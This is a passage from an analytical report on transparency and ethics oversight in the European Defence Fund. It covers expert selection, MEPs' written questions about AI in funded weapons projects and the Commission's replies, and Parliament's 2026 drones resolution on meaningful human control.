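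On the template, the Commission replied that it already had a structured record for such assessments. Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor as Ombudsman, wrote in *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry* (2025) that the Commission will now also ask experts to give reasons for a potential conflict and will record the conflicts of candidates it excludes early. She thanked the Commission for its "genuine efforts". The European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025), presented the outcome as a success for her office. The changes are an improvement, but they were commitments, and neither the letter nor the announcement reports any test of how the new checks work.

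### A small pool

The European Commission's interim evaluation of June 2025 gives the best figures on the experts. The Commission used 113 of them for the 2021 calls, 117 for 2022 and 150 for 2023. Their 380 contracts cost EUR 2.32 million, or about EUR 6,100 each. Only 223 people held those contracts, so about two in five went to somebody who had already had one. Some continuity is useful in a technical job, but the Commission is supposed to rotate its experts. The figures do not show how many of the 223 reviewed ethics.

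The Commission acknowledges in the evaluation that its clearance rule keeps out valuable people, such as former defence personnel who now work as freelancers and have no valid clearance when they apply. Other experts drop out at the last moment because their state is slow to renew their clearance. The Commission also reports a shortage of experts from smaller member states, although it says the pool as a whole has improved significantly.

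The clearance rule probably limits the choice of ethics experts even more. Retired officers have held a clearance before, but most philosophers, human rights lawyers and critics of autonomous weapons have never needed one. If few of them apply, the people who judge whether human control is meaningful will mostly have defence backgrounds, and outsiders cannot check whether this is the case.

According to the European Commission, independent observers of the 2021–2023 calls described the evaluation process as "high quality". The observers' reports are not public. In the passages the Commission quotes, the observers praise the efficiency of the process and the selection of proposals but do not mention the ethics review.

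### Civilian ethics committees

Brunet proposes independent and transparent ethics committees with no members from the military or from organisations with an interest in making or selling arms. The committees would assess whether any of the Fund's projects is controversial under the EU's founding values, including human rights and the promotion of peace. ENAAT's *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* describes the report as the joint work of the alliance and the Centre Delàs.

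This proposal addresses a bias that conflict-of-interest rules miss. An engineer who has built missiles for thirty years may have no shares or relatives in the industry and still find it natural for a machine to select targets. If the committee members' names were public, journalists and researchers could look for such leanings and for undeclared ties to applicants.

Brunet does not explain who would appoint the committees or whether they could block a project. His standard is also so broad that members who took the promotion of peace as their test might reject most weapons, including many that the legislators meant to fund. A narrower mandate, such as checking human control in projects that use AI, would avoid reopening the decision to fund those weapons. Members would still need access to sensitive files, and so probably security clearances. Civilians can obtain these, but requiring them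 would again limit who could serve.

Civilian reviewers would still depend on what applicants tell them, a problem that Brunet himself stresses. If they read the same self-assessment as today's experts, they would know no more about the weapon. They would need the power to demand test results and question the engineers.

A smaller reform would not require changing the regulation, because Article 26 keeps the list of experts secret but does not forbid publishing statistics about them. The Commission could publish how many ethics experts it uses, what their professions are and how many work for defence companies or ministries. This would show whether the ethics panels include people trained in ethics, and it would not expose anyone to pressure as long as the groups were too large for individuals to be identified.

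## What the public and Parliament could find out

Anyone can look up which projects the Fund supports, who takes part in them and how much money they get. It is much harder to find out what a project's AI will do or how its ethics review went. Most of the public information on those points comes from the Commission's answers to MEPs' written questions. Two members of The Left, a small group critical of the Fund, asked most of those questions.

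### What the Commission publishes about a project

The Commission announces the winners of each year's calls together. For the 2025 calls, it promised EUR 1.07 billion to 57 new projects, according to Agence Europe's *Europeans will have to produce more to replace American equipment*. An earlier round of results came with a factsheet for each selected proposal, according to the news site EUbusiness. A factsheet names the participants, gives the budget and describes the project's aims in a few paragraphs.

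EPIIC, the fighter cockpit project from the 2021 calls, shows how little readers can learn about AI from the published information. The public can learn that EPIIC received EUR 75 million to improve how pilots interact with their aircraft, and that the new cockpit will have a virtual assistant. Readers cannot tell from the published description whether the assistant will suggest targets or how often it may be wrong. The Commission does not publish the technical proposal, the ethics self-assessment, the experts' reports or the grant conditions. As Ombudsman, O'Reilly noted that the outcome of the Fund's ethics screenings is not public, and the access requests by ENAAT and Brillaud have not visibly changed that.

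Timing also limits what the factsheets show. The Commission releases them with the results, before it prepares the grant agreements. Applicants meet any ethics requirements during that preparation, so the first version of a factsheet describes the project before any ethics conditions took effect.

Defence research needs some secrecy because an enemy who knows how a system recognises targets can learn to fool it. But the Commission could publish a list of the functions that a project will automate and still keep secret how they work.

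### Parliament's powers over the Fund

Parliament and the Council jointly made the Fund's rules, and together they adopt the EU's annual budget. Each year Parliament also decides whether to approve how the Commission spent it. MEPs could therefore try to cut the Fund's money or censure its management. They do not vote on topics or projects, because the annual work programme and the awards go to the committee of member-state representatives. In its interim evaluation, the European Commission describes the member states as "in the driving seat for setting priorities".

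In March 2019, after Parliament's industry and research committee had backed the deal with the Council on the regulation, ENAAT's *EU Defence Fund provisional agreement sets dangerous precedent against democratic functioning* (2019) warned that the text undermined Parliament's oversight role. The warning applies well to the ethics review, because governments' representatives learn the names on the Commission's list of experts each year, while an MEP who asks for the ethics experts' names does not get them. However, Parliament accepted this arrangement when it later adopted the regulation.

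A single MEP can still submit a written question. The Commission has to reply, normally within six weeks, and Parliament publishes the question and the reply. But the reply can be vague, and the MEP then has to submit another question and wait again, whereas in a committee hearing they can follow up immediately.

### The 2021 answer on AI funding

On 11 May 2021, twelve days after the date of the Fund's regulation, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Fund, answered a question about its spending on AI. In his reply, *Artificial intelligence funding under the European Defence Fund* (European Commission, 2021), he wrote that the Fund had no fixed budget for any technology and that each annual work programme would set its own topics, including some on AI. He expected AI to speed up decisions, improve logistics and protect soldiers on dangerous tasks.

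Breton then restated the autonomous weapons exclusion almost word for word, without explaining what meaningful human control meant. He also promised that the Commission would reject actions that were not ethically acceptable and would monitor the ethics of funded projects. He could only describe the rules, because the Fund had not yet made any awards.

The Fund has no separate AI budget, so its AI work is spread across projects on ships, aircraft, vehicles and much else. MEPs who want to know which AI work it pays for have to ask about one project at a time.

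### Demirel's question about rejected projects

On 13 June 2023, Özlem Demirel, a German member of The Left, asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and therefore modified, suspended or rejected it. If so, she wanted to know how often, at what stage and for what reasons. She also asked who the ethics experts were, and how the Commission made sure that projects complied with Article 36, on weapons reviews.

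Brunet reprints the exchange and dates Breton's answer 5 April 2024, almost ten months after the question. He gives the same date for the answers to six questions submitted in December 2023. The Commission may have cleared a backlog in one day, or the date may be a copying error.

Breton replied that the Commission had not rejected any proposal that received "a conditional ethics clearance" after an ethics assessment. He said the applicants had carried out the ethics recommendations or requirements while preparing their grant agreements.

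Breton's statement means only that no conditionally approved proposal had later been turned down. Because conditional clearance is a form of approval, the statement doesn't show how many proposals failed the review outright. It also leaves out applicants who withdrew and projects that the Commission suspended after signing the grant.

An outright rejection would have been good evidence that the review works, so Breton had a reason to mention one. He didn't, which makes it more likely that there were none, but he could easily have said whether there were any.

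Breton's answer implies that some applicants changed their plans, since they had requirements to implement. He did not say how many or what they changed. His statement covered at most the six proposals that had gone to an ethics assessment by July 2024. With so few cases, the absence of rejections is weak evidence of how strict the review is.

The wording of the question also mattered, because Demirel asked about ethically unacceptable projects, while the autonomous weapons exclusion belongs to the eligibility check. If the Commission had rejected a proposal because it was for an excluded weapon, Breton could have left it out and still answered her question completely.

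Breton wrote that the Commission had chosen the experts for their ethics expertise, and he cited Article 26 as the reason for keeping their names secret. He did not give their countries, fields or affiliations, which Demirel had also asked for.

Breton said that the Commission ensures that projects comply with Article 36, which is puzzling because states carry out these weapons reviews. He did not name any of the steps that Demirel had asked for. The Commission could ask the governments behind a project whether they have started a review, but he did not say whether it does.

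### Questions about individual projects

On 13 December 2023, Demirel and Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of the same group, submitted six questions about six individual projects. Botenga signed all six and Demirel signed four. The projects had received EUR 396.7 million, or 34 per cent of the money awarded in the 2021 calls. One of them, COUNTERACT, develops medical treatments against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The questions about the other five covered AI, and Breton answered them all on 5 April 2024.

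| Project | EU grant (EUR million) | Question about AI | Answer | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPC, a patrol corvette | 60 | Will the ships use AI, and for what? | The project will consider AI for ship control systems and threat assessment | Whether the AI could help choose targets |
| FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles | 94.8 | Which uses of AI are planned for tanks and other vehicles? | The project will consider AI for vehicle control systems and threat assessment | Differences between a tank and a light vehicle |
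| EPIIC, a fighter cockpit | 75 | Which tasks will be automatic, and which AI technologies will the cockpit use? | Pilots always supervise, and the grant agreement contains ethics conditions | The tasks, the technologies and the content of the conditions |
| EICACS, common standards for air combat with crewed aircraft and drones | 74.8 | What are five technical requirements for on-board AI, and how will critical AI be certified? | The project is developing guidance on validating AI | The five requirements |
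| EuroHAPS, surveillance airships and balloons | 43 | Will AI classify targets, how often will it fail, and can it tell military from civilian objects? | The project plans no work on AI | The error rate of any other method |

Breton used nearly the same sentence about "trustworthy" AI for EPC, which designs a warship, and FAMOUS2, which develops armoured vehicles. "Threat assessment" could mean warning the crew of an incoming missile, which would not conflict with the exclusion, or marking a group of people as hostile, which comes close to selecting them as targets. The phrase is more worrying for FAMOUS2 because a tank crew is much more likely than a ship's crew to face soldiers on foot.

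Both projects were still considering their options, so the Commission may not have known much more. The EPC grant paid only for studies and an initial design. Breton did say that FAMOUS2 would not design, build or test new unmanned armoured vehicles. He also confirmed that EPC would look at deploying unmanned vehicles from the ship, but did not say whether they would carry weapons.

The EPIIC answer is the most informative. Breton disclosed that the project had gone through an ethics assessment, which makes it one of the six, and that its grant agreement contained recommendations and conditions. This is good evidence that the review can impose conditions on a combat project that uses AI. It is weaker evidence about human control, because Breton did not describe the conditions, which might require a pilot to confirm every target or only protect test pilots' personal data.

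He also wrote that pilots would "always supervise" all the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. This could mean that pilots would authorise each shot, or that they would step in only if something looked wrong. The MEPs had asked which tasks would be automatic, and a list of those tasks would have made clear which he meant.

Breton listed no technical requirements for EICACS, but this is easier to excuse because the project exists partly to work out how to develop and test military AI. He did say the project was applying the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, the EU's checklist for AI developers.

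Botenga was told clearly that no AI or machine learning was planned for EuroHAPS. This largely answers his concern about biased AI, but not the broader concern about errors, since conventional software with fixed rules can also mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. The exclusion concerns autonomy, whatever the technology, so an assurance that a weapon contains no AI would not show that it was eligible. EuroHAPS itself is developing surveillance technology, not a weapon.

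Breton was far more specific about COUNTERACT. He listed four families of medical products and said how far the project would take each, from laboratory models to an application for market authorisation. Medical research is less sensitive than targeting software, so some difference in detail is reasonable. Still, the answer shows that the Commission can describe a project's planned results in detail.

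### The critics and the case for secrecy

Brunet calls the technical answers "indefinite and insufficient" and takes them as a sign that the Commission wants to hide the projects' real purpose. His description fits the answers on EPC, FAMOUS2 and the cockpit's AI, but not the one on EuroHAPS. He does not prove the motive. Officials describing unfinished designs and protecting companies' secrets would probably also give vague answers. Brunet concludes that the exchange produced no new information, but this overlooks the disclosure about EPIIC's ethics conditions.

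He is more persuasive about what the Commission should disclose. He wants each project to state whether its systems will be able to react autonomously to unexpected situations, in which cases, and how. MEPs would learn much more about human control from these statements than from the phrase "trustworthy AI", and they could check the statements later.

The Commission has given different reasons for secrecy in different cases. It cited the regulation when it withheld the experts' names, and the protection of its decision-making when it first refused ENAAT's request for guidance documents. In late 2025 it cited the confidentiality of its dealings with companies in response to Botenga's questions about ACTUS, a drone project, and about whether technology developed with the Fund's money could end up outside the EU. In *Requests for the transfer of ownership of results by non-EU parent entities*,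 Botenga (2025) asked on 1 October whether the Commission had received any such requests.

Andrius Kubilius, the commissioner for defence and space, replied on 12 December. He wrote that the Commission has to assess such transfers, but that the companies' notifications "are not meant to be public", and neither are its replies (European Commission, 2025). The Commission would not release a notification without the consent of the company that had received the money. Botenga had asked whether any requests existed, which the Commission could have answered without releasing a document or naming a company. The exchange shows how little MEPs can learn about what happens to a project's results, though it was not about human control.

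None of these reasons explains why the Commission publishes so few totals. Its 2025 evaluation gave the number of ethics screenings and assessments, with no obvious harm to companies or experts. The Commission could also publish how many proposals received conditional clearance, how many failed the ethics review and how many it found ineligible under the exclusion. In its 2024 access request, ENAAT recalled that Breton had promised MEPs the greatest possible transparency about the ethics checks, and complained that no concrete action had followed. The evaluation's figures provide a little of that transparency.

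### Parliament's attention since 2024

There is no known written question, committee debate or resolution from 2024 to 2026 in which MEPs directly asked the Commission whether the Fund is respecting the exclusion. One may exist, since debates in the security and defence committee or the industry committee are harder to search than written questions. An MEP could ask how many proposals the Commission has rejected under Article 10(6), and what evidence applicants must provide that meaningful human control is possible.

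Parliament still opposes autonomous weapons. Turek notes that in February 2022 it called for negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, describes Parliament as supporting both military AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The European Parliament's most recent major text on the subject gives more weight to the support. On 22 January 2026, Parliament adopted the resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare* by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. MEPs pointed to Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases, and to the technology that let the drones identify and engage military targets autonomously. They encouraged the Fund to continue supporting programmes such as AIR-D-EPE, which would advance AI for the autonomous operation and navigation of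 drones. This request was compatible with the Fund's rules, because the drones in that operation attacked parked aircraft and the exclusion covers only strikes against humans.

In the same resolution, MEPs asked for a human in the loop to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force. This is stricter than the exclusion, which requires only that such control be possible. But they addressed the request to the member states, not to the Commission, which runs the Fund. They did mention human oversight when they encouraged the Fund to support AI systems that coordinate several platforms.

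In another paragraph, MEPs wrote that money for developing and producing drones should depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Read literally, this excludes ethics and so conflicts with the Fund's ethics review. MEPs probably meant to exclude environmental and social conditions, which the heading above the paragraph mentions. In any case, a resolution cannot override the Fund's regulation.

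In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* (2026), the European Commission replied to about thirty of the resolution's more than 300 paragraphs. The replies cover supply chains, small companies, testing sites and cooperation with Ukraine, among other subjects. The Commission did not respond to the paragraph on the Fund and autonomous drones, or to the one on meaningful human control.
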